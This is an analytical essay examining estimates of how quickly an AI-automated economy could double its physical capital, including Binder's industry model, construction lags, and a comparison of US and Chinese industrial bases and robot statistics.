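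The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would earn $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That price assumes the robots are made in existing factories that have years to recover their costs. Having to build new factories quickly raises the payback time to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about a year.

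Both methods leave out part of the supply chain. The $5.4 trillion doesn't include the power plants, mines and railways that supply manufacturers, which also have to grow. The robot's earnings are based on the wage of a worker who has equipment to use, but another robot would earn much less in a plant whose machines already run all day. Binder's tables include both the suppliers and the equipment, so his estimate is better.

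The two estimates are not entirely independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments. Davidson and Hadshar's note is also less definite than its headline figure. In the appendix, after discussing how the real world would differ from their hypothetical case, they put the first doublings at "a few years, rather than months or decades". They cite solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as precedents, since their numbers doubled about every two years when demand was high.

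### Whether growth would speed up

Davidson and Hadshar expect the doubling time to shrink as robots become cheaper to make. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles, a pattern known as an experience curve. They cite an estimate that, for the economy as a whole, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. If robots, and the factories that make them, cost half as much to build, the same factories can produce twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They think this would happen after one to five doublings of production.

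If cost halves every three doublings, the first three doublings might take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. The total time stays under six years however many doublings follow, so the pattern must end at some point. Davidson and Hadshar look to biology for a limit. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, which suggests machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar expect the fastest growth to come from nanotechnology, which would build things from extremely small machines and is much more speculative.

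Binder's historical result is a reason for caution. American industry has doubled its output several times since 1947 and learned a great deal, yet its self-reproduction rate has fallen by more than half. Experience curves track total cost, and much of the past saving was in labour, which would already be nearly free in an automated economy. To reproduce faster, the industry would have to use less machinery, material and time to make each new machine. Engineers have had little reason to minimise these until now, so there may be easy gains, but past experience curves are poor evidence of how large they would be. Davidson and Hadshar also point out that whichever type of capital improves most slowly could stall growth.

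### What the accounts leave out

Binder's result depends on full automation, meaning that robots can do every job in construction, mining and manufacturing, including repairs, at the assumed cost. He acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. He disagrees with those who accept full automation and still expect growth of a few percentage points.

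The tables are in dollars, which Binder uses as a stand-in for tonnes and kilowatt-hours. This works reasonably well for steel, but less well for parts that are cheap today because few people want them. The tables also group reducers and gear grinders with much larger industries. The capital figures are coarser still, covering only about 70 groups of industries, so a maker of gear grinders gets the same ratio of capital to output as other machinery makers. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, so the calculation assumes that American industry makes imported machine tools and magnets by its usual methods.

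But a scarce part does not necessarily lower the long-run growth rate. If a reducer plant needs only ordinary buildings and machines, an automated economy can build more reducer plants first, which delays fast growth but hardly slows it afterward. The rate falls only if the part takes an unusual amount of capital or time to make. Computer chips are the most likely example. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader argues that chip production is so complex, and the waits for equipment so long, that more money might not expand it fast enough. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs and that the industry can start more plants to make up for slow ones. He concedes that figures for a larger industry may hide the problem. By Part 4, he thinks chips, robots and vehicles could plausibly limit growth more than energy does.

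The calculation also assumes that twice as many factories produce twice as much. Samuel Hammond, in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), objects to economic models that assume this, including those in Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which predict explosive growth by default once AI can do most or all human work. He argues that even slightly diminishing returns eventually bring growth back to a normal pace. That is true, but it could take a long time. If output were proportional to capital to the power 0.9, each doubling of capital would reduce output per unit of capital by about 7 per cent. After ten doublings, when capital was about a thousand times as large, output per unit of capital would have halved. Scarce land and ore would probably matter before then.

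Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. This seems right, because the self-reproduction rate measures the fastest an economy could grow if it reinvested everything in the best possible mix of industries, but not how likely anyone is to build such an economy.

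### Objections to very fast growth

People may still have to do some tasks. Binder replies that if they had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of them. By then, he expects, AI would have learned the remaining tasks too. This arithmetic assumes that the freed workers can learn the remaining task quickly. If the task were repairing old furnaces, which takes years to learn, the economy would start with roughly the number of fitters it needs for today's output and could grow only as fast as it trained new ones, which is much slower than doubling every year. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham 2026), a draft essay, avoids the problem by defining AGI as able to do everything that people can, so any such bottleneck means that AGI has not yet arrived. That definition is consistent, but it moves the disagreement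 to when such AGI will exist.

People may also prefer human teachers, singers or babysitters, but Binder is clearly right that this doesn't stop anyone from building more steel mills. Human services would become expensive relative to goods while physical output kept growing.

Binder accepts that regulation will slow deployment but doubts that it could stop an automated economy everywhere. If one American state forbids the robots, investors will go to another, and if the United States forbids them, China may not. Cunningham adds that stronger growth gives people a stronger incentive to get around the rules. These are good reasons to expect that some government would eventually allow an automated economy, but weaker reasons to expect it soon. Many rich cities have blocked profitable housing for decades while other cities built it. A permissive country would also need chips and precision machine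 tools, which come from a small number of countries, so an agreement among those suppliers could delay its automation by years.

In its summary of the podcast, Forethought claims annual doubling even under "heavy regulation". Binder's published calculations include regulation only as slower construction, if at all. With round-the-clock staffing, an average delay of two years for buildings would lengthen his doubling time to about 1.4 years, so slow permits alone would not prevent rapid growth. A cap on the number of robots or on electricity use would slow growth much more.

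A more fundamental objection is that there may be too little demand to justify building all these factories. Hammond argues that production has to end in consumption, so if owners spent all their income on more capital, output would exceed what people want to buy, profits would collapse, and the new factories would stand empty like China's unsold apartment blocks. Binder replies that bringing everyone in the world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. States would also want weapons and the industry to make them.

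Tenfold growth takes only a little over three doublings, so Binder's first point covers perhaps the first five years. It also holds only if people can pay. If wages fall because robots do the work, billions of people may want houses but lack the money to buy them, unless governments tax the owners of the machines and share the proceeds. Military demand doesn't depend on consumers and has no obvious upper limit. A lack of demand therefore seems unlikely to stop the first few doublings, but what happens after that could depend on who gets the income and how much states fear each other.

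A final objection is that firms take years to adopt even very good technology. Binder thinks this slow diffusion could only delay fast growth. He regards a few years' delay as unimportant compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and he notes that firms and people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Cunningham supports the point with a calculation. Suppose that potential output doubles every year, but actual output closes the gap so slowly that half of any fixed gap would remain after 20 years. After five years, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and actual output has more than doubled. If we continue the same calculation, actual output eventually doubles every year too, about four and a half years behind potential output.

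This works only if potential output keeps doubling no matter how slowly firms adopt the technology. That may be true of software, which companies can improve before most customers use it. New factories, however, have to be built with equipment and materials from existing ones. If makers of machine tools, steel and power equipment are slow to automate, the capital needed for the next round of factories won't be ready, and each round will start late. Slow adoption by these firms would therefore lower the growth rate itself, while slow adoption by hospitals or law firms would hardly affect physical growth.

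## How long before AI expands its own physical capital

An automated industry might double about once a year if it had the right mix of factories and enough robots to run them, but no country has either yet. Engineers would first have to develop robots that can do most physical jobs, and manufacturers would have to make millions of them. The robots would then have to build power plants, steel mills and factories until output had doubled. The evidence on how long these steps would take varies widely in quality.

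| Step | Estimated length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| From capable digital workers to capable robots | Unknown, from almost nothing to decades | Judgement |
| From capable robots to about 6 million of them | 3 to 4.5 years | Past production surges and supplies of parts |
| From full automation to twice the electricity output | 4 to 5 years | A model built on official industry data |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total, because the last estimate starts from almost no robots and already includes much of the time needed to build them.

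### From digital workers to capable robots

Forethought expects AI to automate physical work later than cognitive work. It estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less. For robots, it guesses a doubling time of one to four years, based on Goldman Sachs estimates of how fast their costs fall. But nobody can predict when a robot will be able to fit a pump seal by touch, and knowing how fast prices fall doesn't help much.

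In Part 5 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that an AI that can do all cognitive work would probably know which robots and machines to build in place of human labour. The argument implies that replacing human labour is a solvable problem, but it gives no estimate of how many years the solution would take.

Well-informed people disagree widely about how long this will take. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died, which would require all three steps in some form. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks that point is nearly imminent. Lee, who writes about AI for *Understanding AI*, thinks it might never come.

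The wait could also be short because robotics companies are already developing robots without the help of better digital workers. If their robots become capable at about the same time as the digital workers, there will be no gap.

### From capable robots to millions of them

Manufacturing and construction employ about 21 million Americans. If each capable humanoid robot replaces 3.6 workers, about 6 million robots could do all of those jobs.

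In the scenario by Denain and Rivière, production rises over three years from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 1.5 and 10 million a year, excluding their most extreme case. If growth were steady, manufacturers would have made a total of 6 million after roughly three to four and a half years. Other countries would want many of these robots, but factories would need fewer humanoids because fixed arms and driverless vehicles would do much of the work.

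### A simple model of the first doubling

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a small model of how an automated sector could overtake the rest of the economy. Investors take a fraction s of the existing economy's yearly output, Y, and use it to build automated factories. These factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital, K, also grows at their self-reproduction rate, g. Each year, then, the automated sector gains

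dK/dt = gK + sY.

If it starts with nothing and the rest of the economy stays the same size, its capital after t years is

K = (sY/g)·(e^(gt) − 1).

Total output has doubled when the automated sector also produces Y a year. For that it needs capital of κY, where κ is the capital required per unit of yearly output. Setting K equal to κY and solving for the time gives

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + gκ/s).

Suppose g is 0.6 and κ is 3, which is roughly the value of κ for the American economy as a whole. About 13 per cent of US output goes into buildings, equipment and housing, and Binder treats this as an upper bound on s. If all of it went to the automated sector, the first doubling would take 4.5 years. If only 0.1 per cent of US output did, it would take 12.5 years. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years. The table shows the number of years to the first doubling for different values of g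 and s.

| Share of output invested | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| 5% | 9.8 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 15.0 | 8.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 22.7 | 12.5 | 6.8 |

At g = 0.6, cutting the investment to a tenth adds a little under four years. The automated sector needs outside money mainly at the start, because after about 14 months it produces more new capital than investors add.

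The values of g and κ are not fully consistent. If a factory needs $3 of capital to produce $1 a year and reinvests the whole dollar, its capital can grow by at most a third a year, not by 60 per cent. A κ of 3 describes an economy with many houses and shopping centres, while a sector that grows at 60 per cent a year can need no more than about $1.67 of capital per dollar of output. If κ is 1.67, the first doubling takes 3.6 years instead of 4.5, but the extra output would be mostly steel and machinery. A κ of 3 is more sensible for doubling the output of what Americans buy today.

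### Why machinery grows quickly and electricity slowly

Binder's full model covers 71 industries, with no separate automated sector. Each industry is limited by its installed equipment and by what it can get from the others. At every moment an imaginary planner decides how much each industry produces and which ones get new capital. Household consumption and foreign trade stay at today's levels, so any extra machine tools have to come from American plants.

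A planner who wants a very large number of ships or shoes in ten years' time should first build up the industries that make the economy grow fastest, and switch to making ships or shoes towards the end. The choice of final product therefore hardly affects the early plan. Economists call this result the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway, because a driver with a long way to go does best to get on the motorway first and leave it near the destination.

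In the model, output of machinery and basic metals doubles within months. Machinery is only about 1 per cent of American output, so doubling it takes a small share of the country's steel, electronics and construction crews. Construction output takes somewhat longer to double. Utilities, mostly electricity, take the longest because the industry is already large and a power plant needs a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity it sells. Everything else needs energy, so Binder measures the economy's size by the output of utilities. The next table gives the years until that output reaches two, four and eight times its present level, not counting construction delays.

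| | Twice | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, current hours | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Paying for robots and computing, current hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same, with round-the-clock operation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

With robots paid for and hours at current levels, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. Most of the first doubling time goes into enlarging the industries that make and install power equipment. Once those industries are big enough, they can add power plants almost as fast as the fully rebuilt economy could.

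Running everything around the clock shortens the first doubling by almost two years. Some of that saving presumably comes from existing power plants. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Federal Reserve figures that put utilities at 73 per cent of capacity, so running them at full capacity would yield about 37 per cent more electricity without new construction. Power plants stand idle partly because people use less electricity at night and in mild weather. Factories that never close would use some of that idle capacity, but a grid with no reserve would fail whenever a large plant broke down.

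The model's robot numbers seem ambitious but not absurd. With round-the-clock operation, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. If humanoid production grew at a steady rate through the middle of Denain and Rivière's range (5 to 10 million a year after three years), manufacturers would have made 13 to 28 million after four years. At the rates they call clearly achievable, the total would be only 4 to 8 million. Binder compares his results with the same research and allows for some extra delay while the first robot factories start up.

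### Saving and delays together

Construction delays and household consumption both lengthen the wait. Binder applies the same delay to every kind of capital, and lets consumption rise with output but never fall below today's level. All the results below are in years and assume round-the-clock operation.

| Share of output saved | Delay | Twice the electricity | Four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70% | None | 2.4 | 3.8 |
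| More than 70% | Half a year | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 50% | None | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 | 8.4 |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 | More than 10 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. In his August 2026 article, he estimates that electricity would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Saving more than about 70 per cent of output doesn't speed up growth, because at that rate the industries that make capital goods are already growing as fast as they can.

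The plausible range depends on people saving far more than they do now. US private investment is about 18 per cent of output. If the economy saved 20 per cent, electricity output would take nearly six years to double without delays, and perhaps seven or more with a half-year delay. A boom could raise saving a good deal without anyone choosing to save more, because the profits would go to companies that want to reinvest them, unless voters demanded a share of the profits.

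### Why old buildings and machines help little

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but converting some of it to new uses would make electricity output double only a few months sooner, even if an unrealistically large part of its value could be reused. Binder gets this result by letting the planner demolish capital in any industry and reuse part of its value elsewhere. For example, the planner can recover some of the construction work that went into a shopping centre by moving a factory into it or salvaging its steel.

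Most of this capital is in use, and the planner isn't allowed to reduce living standards. Much of the rest is unsuited to industrial production. Houses, shops and hospitals make up a large part of the $50 trillion, and a house contains very little that a turbine plant needs.

Binder also finds that putting off purchases of durable goods, such as cars and washing machines, makes almost no difference. He puts these goods at less than 2 per cent of consumption, which looks low. In official US accounts, durable goods make up more than a tenth of consumer spending, although that figure includes imports and shops' margins. Car plants are also among the most useful buildings to convert, as the wartime production of tanks and aircraft showed.

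The test also seems to leave out construction delays, so it counts the concrete saved by converting a building but not the time. A company that moves into an empty car plant saves perhaps a year compared with building on a bare site, and in a race to expand, that year may be worth more than the building. In the first two years, conversion probably helps more than Binder's result suggests, but it probably helps hardly at all later, when the economy has run out of suitable plants.

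### What a construction lag does to growth

A construction lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and getting its first useful output. A short formula shows its effect on growth. Suppose an economy's capital would grow at rate A if everything started work at once. If new capital takes τ years to become useful, the machines that start work today are the ones the economy could afford τ years ago, when it was smaller. In an economy that grows at rate g, it was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so

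g = A·e^(−gτ).

The growth rate is on both sides of the equation because a delay of the same length holds back a fast-growing economy more than a slow one. The easiest way to solve the equation is to guess a growth rate, put it into the right-hand side, and repeat with the result. With A = 0.8 and a lag of half a year, a guess of 0.60 gives 0.593, and 0.593 gives 0.595. The answer settles at about 0.59.

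| Lag | Growth rate a year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.03 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.17 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.41 |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.84 |

Binder's detailed calculation in Part 1 gives nearly the same result. With half-year lags for both buildings and equipment, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.58.

Lags reduce growth by a larger share in a faster-growing economy. If better production methods raised A to 2, near the top of Binder's central range, a half-year lag would cut growth by 43 per cent, to 1.13, compared with a cut of 26 per cent when A is 0.8. To double every four months, an economy would therefore have to build its factories in weeks.

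The average lag is shorter than the construction time, because builders don't pay for everything on the first day. If a factory takes a year to build, builders lay the foundations a year before they become useful but install the last machines only a few days before. Binder assumes the average lag is half the construction time. His figure of half a year for buildings therefore implies that construction takes about a year, which is good but ordinary practice today. He thinks robot crews working day and night could finish in three to six months.

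Lags slow the first doubling more than they slow steady growth. In the model, a half-year lag adds about 1.7 years to the time it takes electricity output to double. The added time is more than three times the lag because the economy has to go through several rounds of building, each of which has to wait for the one before. It needs more machine-tool plants before it can equip more turbine plants, and more turbine plants before it can build many more power plants. Binder also assumes that nothing useful is under construction on the first day, which is a little too pessimistic.

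### How long data centres and power plants take

Data centres show how fast a company can build when money is hardly a constraint. Elon Musk's company xAI installed the first 100,000 AI chips of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, and said that it took another 92 days to double the number. It saved time by moving into an empty factory. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe built on open ground at a site that OpenAI uses. It began work in June 2024, and the first two buildings were running by September 2025, about 15 months later. By the rule of thumb above, the lag was roughly two months for Memphis and seven for Abilene.

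Electricity is harder to get. Colossus ran partly on trailer-mounted gas turbines before it had a bigger grid connection, and the turbines led to a long dispute about air pollution and permits. Companies that wanted large permanent turbines in 2025 faced waits of several years. According to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a typical American power project that opened in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier, compared with less than two years for projects that opened in 2008. Nuclear plants take longer still. Builders poured the first concrete for the third reactor at Vogtle, in Georgia, in March 2013, and the reactor began commercial operation in July 2023.

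Crews can build a large solar farm in about a year, so most of the five-year wait for a grid connection isn't construction time. Developers spend very little on panels or steel while they wait for permission to connect. The wait delays the first new power plants, but it slows growth after that only if grid operators can't approve more projects each year. Digital workers could do the engineering studies behind those approvals in days, but the grid would still need new lines and transformers, and landowners could still object to the lines. A factory can avoid the grid by generating its own electricity, as xAI did, though usually at a higher cost.

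The Vogtle nuclear plant tied up billions of dollars for a decade. A lag of about five years would be ruinous for an economy that could otherwise double every year, so such an economy would build solar farms, gas plants or much simpler reactors instead.

On this evidence, half a year seems about right as an average lag for factories and data centres but optimistic for power. In Binder's model, if everything had a one-year lag and half of output were saved, electricity output would first double after 5.8 years. Since only power plants and the grid are that slow, 4.3 to 5.8 years from the start of construction seems more likely.

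### If automation doesn't arrive all at once

Binder's model switches from today's economy to full automation on a single day, and the planner starts to rebuild everything that same day. He acknowledges that investors may take time to react and that early construction will be slower because robot crews will still be learning. He also expects companies to have automated a good deal and built more capital-goods plants before that day. He doesn't estimate whether this head start outweighs the delays.

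The simple model gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. The numbers below come from starting with the case where g = 0.6, κ = 3 and 13 per cent of output is invested, and changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Years to the first doubling |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5 |
| The automated sector already has a year's worth of that investment | 3.7 |
| Cautious investors put in only 1 per cent of output for two years | 6.2 |
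| The sector grows at half speed for two years while it learns | 4.9 |
| Slow permits halve its growth rate for good | 6.9 |

Learning adds little delay, because in the first two years most of the sector's capital comes from outside rather than from its own factories. Investors' caution adds more delay for the same reason. An early start helps much only if it is very large. A year's investment at 13 per cent of output would be around $4 trillion in today's America. If companies had already built automated factories worth 1 per cent of output, or roughly $300 billion, the first doubling would come about a month sooner.

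Early investment in ordinary industry could help more than early investment in robots. A turbine plant or steel mill that people run today would be just as useful to an automated economy, which would otherwise have to build it. People can also start the expansion before the robots are ready. Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs during the early investment boom. If digital workers planned the work and trained the new hires, this could shorten the wait by a year or more, but it would work only until the country ran short of electricians.

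The same boom could produce a political reaction. A commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff*, another posting of Part 1, predicts economy-wide inflation and a jump in interest rates, which would hurt people who had lost good jobs and could neither repay nor refinance their debts. Binder's planner doesn't have to answer to these voters, but a government could respond to them by capping prices or taxing the new factories. Either would reduce the investment that the first few years depend on.

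Investors may also hesitate, because a company that orders a turbine plant is betting that robots will soon be good enough to run it and that customers will still want turbines when it opens. Machine-tool builders, after three bad years, may want to see orders before they expand. If each industry waits for the next one to expand, the economy can stay near the 1 per cent row of the simple model for some time, even when expanding together would be profitable for all of them. Advance orders from governments or large AI companies could get them to expand, as wartime contracts did for aircraft makers.

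It should be possible to tell fairly early whether the expansion has begun. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* proposes a set of indicators and grades each from "contradictory evidence" to "strong evidence" of a takeoff. One is the share of a product's value that goes to capital rather than labour across its whole supply chain, which would approach 100 per cent if machines were making machines without people. Another is energy use, which will be a late signal if Binder's model is right about the order in which industries grow. In that model, output of machine tools and basic metals could double within months of the start, while electricity output would take years to double.

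## The industrial bases of the United States and China

How soon an automated economy could double its output depends partly on the steel mills, power plants and machine shops it starts with. Binder's model starts from the American economy, and he found no reliable data to do the same calculation for China. Industrial statistics show how much each country already makes and how fast its output has grown, though they can't replace such a model.

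### The main figures

Manufacturing value added is what factories earn from sales minus what they pay for materials, energy and services. The World Bank publishes it for China, and the US Commerce Department publishes it for the United States. The World Steel Association publishes steel figures, UN Trade and Development counts merchant ships, and both governments publish electricity output.

Factory workers in China are hard to count. The country's 2023 economic census counted 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed people, according to ameliakmichael's *China's Robot Density is Overstated*. The American figure for that year is 12.9 million. At the end of 2024, China had 2,027,000 industrial robots in use, according to IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025), and the United States had 393,700, according to Control Design's *US lags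 behind China in factory robot deployment* (2025).

| | Year | China | United States | China as a multiple of the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | 2024 | $4.7 trillion | $2.9 trillion | 1.6 | World Bank, US Commerce Department |
| Factory employees | 2023 | 105 million | 12.9 million | 8 | ameliakmichael |
| Crude steel, tonnes | 2025 | 960 million | 82 million | 12 | World Steel Association |
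| Share of the world's new merchant ships, by tonnage | 2024 | over 50% | about 0.1% | about 500 | UN Trade and Development |
| Electricity generated, terawatt-hours | 2024 | 10,100 | 4,400 | 2.3 | National statistics |
| Growth in yearly generation, terawatt-hours | 2014–2024 | 4,300 | 280 | 15 | National statistics |
| Industrial robots installed | 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 | 8.6 | IFR, Control Design |
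| Industrial robots installed | 2025 | 354,000 | 38,500 | 9.2 | IFR |
| Industrial robots in use | 2024 | 2,027,000 | 393,700 | 5.1 | IFR, Control Design |

China leads in every row, by factors ranging from 1.6 to about 500. The steel figure probably overstates its lead in making machines, because a lot of Chinese steel goes into apartment blocks and bridges. Total electricity probably understates that lead, because industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity and only about a quarter of America's. Chinese industry therefore consumes roughly six times as much electricity as American industry.

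Over ten years, China increased its yearly electricity generation by about as much as all American power plants produce in a year. American generation hardly grew in that time, so the firms that make transformers and string power lines had little reason to expand. In Binder's model, expanding such firms takes up most of the first doubling, and China has already done much of that expansion. In 2024, China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar panels, equal to more than a fifth of the capacity of all American power plants, though panels produce at full capacity for only a small part of the day.

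The shipbuilding figures leave out warships, which American yards still build. The United States has hardly any merchant shipbuilding industry left. CSIS calculated that one Chinese state company built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the whole American industry had built since the Second World War.

### Robots bought in 2025

In 2025, China installed as many industrial robots every 40 days as the United States did in the whole year. China's annual installations rose by almost 60,000, more than the entire American market. IFR reports that the United States overtook Japan as the second-largest buyer, helped by 12 per cent growth at home and a 19 per cent fall in Japan.

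The gap is much wider than average in electronics and among the firms that make machines. Chinese metal and machinery companies, which make products such as pumps, gears and machine tools, installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026). American companies in the same group installed about 3,000, by IFR's preliminary count. The ratio is about 26 to 1 if the two countries classify their buyers in the same way. In car making it was about 6 to 1, with 78,900 robots in China and 13,500 in America. In electronics it was roughly 32 to 1, with 96,400 in China and about 3,000 in America.

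Some of this demand is unsteady. Popa reports that Chinese food and drink companies bought 86 per cent more robots in 2024 but 37 per cent fewer in 2025, when textile makers bought 92 per cent fewer. IFR's *China Installs 59 Percent of World's Industrial Robots* (2026) forecasts that China's yearly installations will grow by an average of 5 to 10 per cent a year until 2029, which would take them to between 430,000 and 520,000. If US installations kept growing at their 2025 rate of 12 per cent a year, they would take almost 20 years to reach the number that China installed in 2025.

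### Robot density and its revision

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 factory employees. For several years it seemed to show that China was ahead of the United States even after allowing for China's size. American think tanks used it this way, as in ITIF's *China Surpassed the United States in Industrial Robot Density in 2021* (2023). IFR's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* ranked China third in the world for 2023, with a density of 470, and the United States tenth, with 295.

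The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) overstated China's robot density because it counted too few factory workers. Dividing China's 1.76 million robots by the published density, ameliakmichael found that the IFR must have assumed about 37 million workers. That is close to an official series covering only "urban non-private units", a category left over from the planned economy that excludes private companies. With the census figure of 105 million employees, density in 2023 falls from 470 to 167 robots per 10,000 employees.

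In April 2026 IFR published a new figure for China's robot density in 2024, based on updated Chinese labour data. China had 166 robots per 10,000 employees and ranked 22nd, while the United States had 307 and ranked eighth. IFR's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) has since put the 2025 figures at 193 for China and 323 for the United States.

The figures 167 and 166 are close partly by coincidence, because they are for different years. With 2,027,000 robots, a density of 166 implies about 122 million workers, roughly the census total including the self-employed. If only employees were counted, China's density in 2024 would have been 193. Both densities are well below the American figure.

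The revision left the number of robots unchanged. In 2024 China had about five times as many robots as the United States but at least eight times as many factory workers, many of them in workshops that sew, pack or assemble by hand. A clothing factory that hires 2,000 people and buys no robots lowers the country's robot density without making any other factory less automated. China had fewer robots per worker than the United States but more relative to manufacturing value added, with about 430 per billion dollars compared with about 135.

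Robot density helps show how much manual work is left to automate, and by that measure China still has a lot. The total number of robots is a better guide to how many machines AI workers could operate.

China is also catching up on robot density. Its density rose by 147 per cent between 2020 and 2025, according to IFR's *Roboterdichte*, against about 24 per cent in North America. If both countries repeated their 2025 growth every year, China would pass the United States around 2031. But the figures are not precise enough to show which country leads when the two are close. South Korea's density fell from 1,220 to 1,066 in a year when its factories installed 30,000 robots. If the workforce had not changed, the factories would have had to scrap about 80,000 robots to cause that fall, so a change in the data is a more likely explanation.

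### Why China has so much more industry

In 2025, China installed about 34 robots per 10,000 factory employees and the United States about 30. Because these rates are similar, most of the gap in total installations comes from the larger size of China's manufacturing sector, which is due mostly to factors other than robots.

Chinese manufacturers benefit from large domestic demand. China made about 34 million vehicles in 2025, and the United States made about 10 million. A supplier with more customers nearby can afford a specialised machine that would stand idle half the time in a smaller market. Chinese robot makers sold 195,000 robots at home in 2025, five times as many as all robot makers sold in the United States, so they can spread the cost of a new design over far more units.

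Suppliers also tend to gather in one place. Wenling, a city in Zhejiang province, has hundreds of firms that make pumps or pump parts. A pump maker there can have a new housing cast, machined and coated without leaving the city, and if the first one leaks, the foundry's engineer can inspect it the same afternoon. An American competitor may have to wait weeks for each attempt. Digital workers could reduce this advantage by finding suppliers and catching errors before anyone pours metal, but American firms would still have to ship the castings.

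State finance has paid for much of the expansion. CSIS estimated that China spent at least 1.7 per cent of its GDP on industrial policy in 2019, more than four times the American share. A 2025 working paper by economists at the International Monetary Fund put the cost at about 4 per cent of GDP a year. The support includes grants, cheap loans and cheap land. After the property market slumped in 2021, Chinese banks shifted much of their lending from developers to manufacturers.

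China also builds factories quickly and has many experienced workers. Tesla's Shanghai plant took eight months to build. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, said in 2017 that China's tooling engineers could fill several football fields, while he doubted that America's would fill a room. In 2023 the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC delayed its first Arizona plant because it couldn't find enough workers experienced in installing its equipment.

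These causes reinforce each other, and it is hard to say how much each one contributes. Toolmakers gain experience because there are so many tools to make, and contractors build a factory quickly when they have recently finished a similar one. A country that subsidised its factories but lacked the suppliers or the toolmakers would get much less for its money.

### Robots in China's Five-Year Plan

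China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, puts robotics at the centre of industrial policy. It aims to turn AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main driver of growth, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy*. It also emphasises technological self-reliance and modernising older industries. Ministries and provinces then write more detailed plans to fit its general direction. In 2025 the government had already announced a state-backed venture fund that it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over 20 years for robotics, AI and other new technologies.

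In 2023 Chinese ministries set an earlier target of doubling robot density between 2020 and 2025, and the country easily exceeded it, according to IFR's revised count. IFR's president, Jane Heffner, attributes China's success to the national robotics strategy it began ten years ago.

This gives the strategy too much credit. Japan adopted a national robot strategy in 2015, but its factories bought fewer robots in 2025 than in 2024. IFR mentions another cause, the shortage of workers in an ageing population. IFR also represents an industry that benefits when governments adopt such strategies, and Heffner is an executive at Teradyne Robotics, as Popa notes. The plans probably made robots cheaper and more plentiful in China, but they would have achieved much less without millions of cars and phones to assemble.

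China made no progress towards self-reliance in robots in 2025 by the simplest measure, market share. Chinese brands' share of the home market fell from 57 to 55 per cent because foreign suppliers' sales grew by 27 per cent. Foreign brands sold about 159,000 robots in China, but they made some of these in their own factories there, so market share by brand overstates how much China depends on imports.

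### American policy and its results

The United States has no equivalent plan for robots. IFR reports that A3, the main US automation trade group, proposed one to lawmakers in 2026. The plan would create a federal robotics office and a national commission, and add tax incentives, retraining, new safety standards and a requirement that the government buy American robots.

The US government has tried to bring factories back with subsidies, tax breaks and tariffs. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion in grants for chip plants, and another law that year subsidised batteries and clean energy. Spending on factory construction roughly tripled between 2021 and 2024, then began to fall. A 2025 tax law lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of new equipment, and of many new factory buildings if construction starts before 2029.

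Donald Trump raised tariffs on most imported steel and aluminium to 50 per cent in June 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down his broader tariffs, which relied on an emergency-powers law, but the metal tariffs rely on a different law. The October 2026 decision on robots and industrial machinery allows negotiations until about April 2027, and by December 2026 it had given American robot makers no tariff protection.

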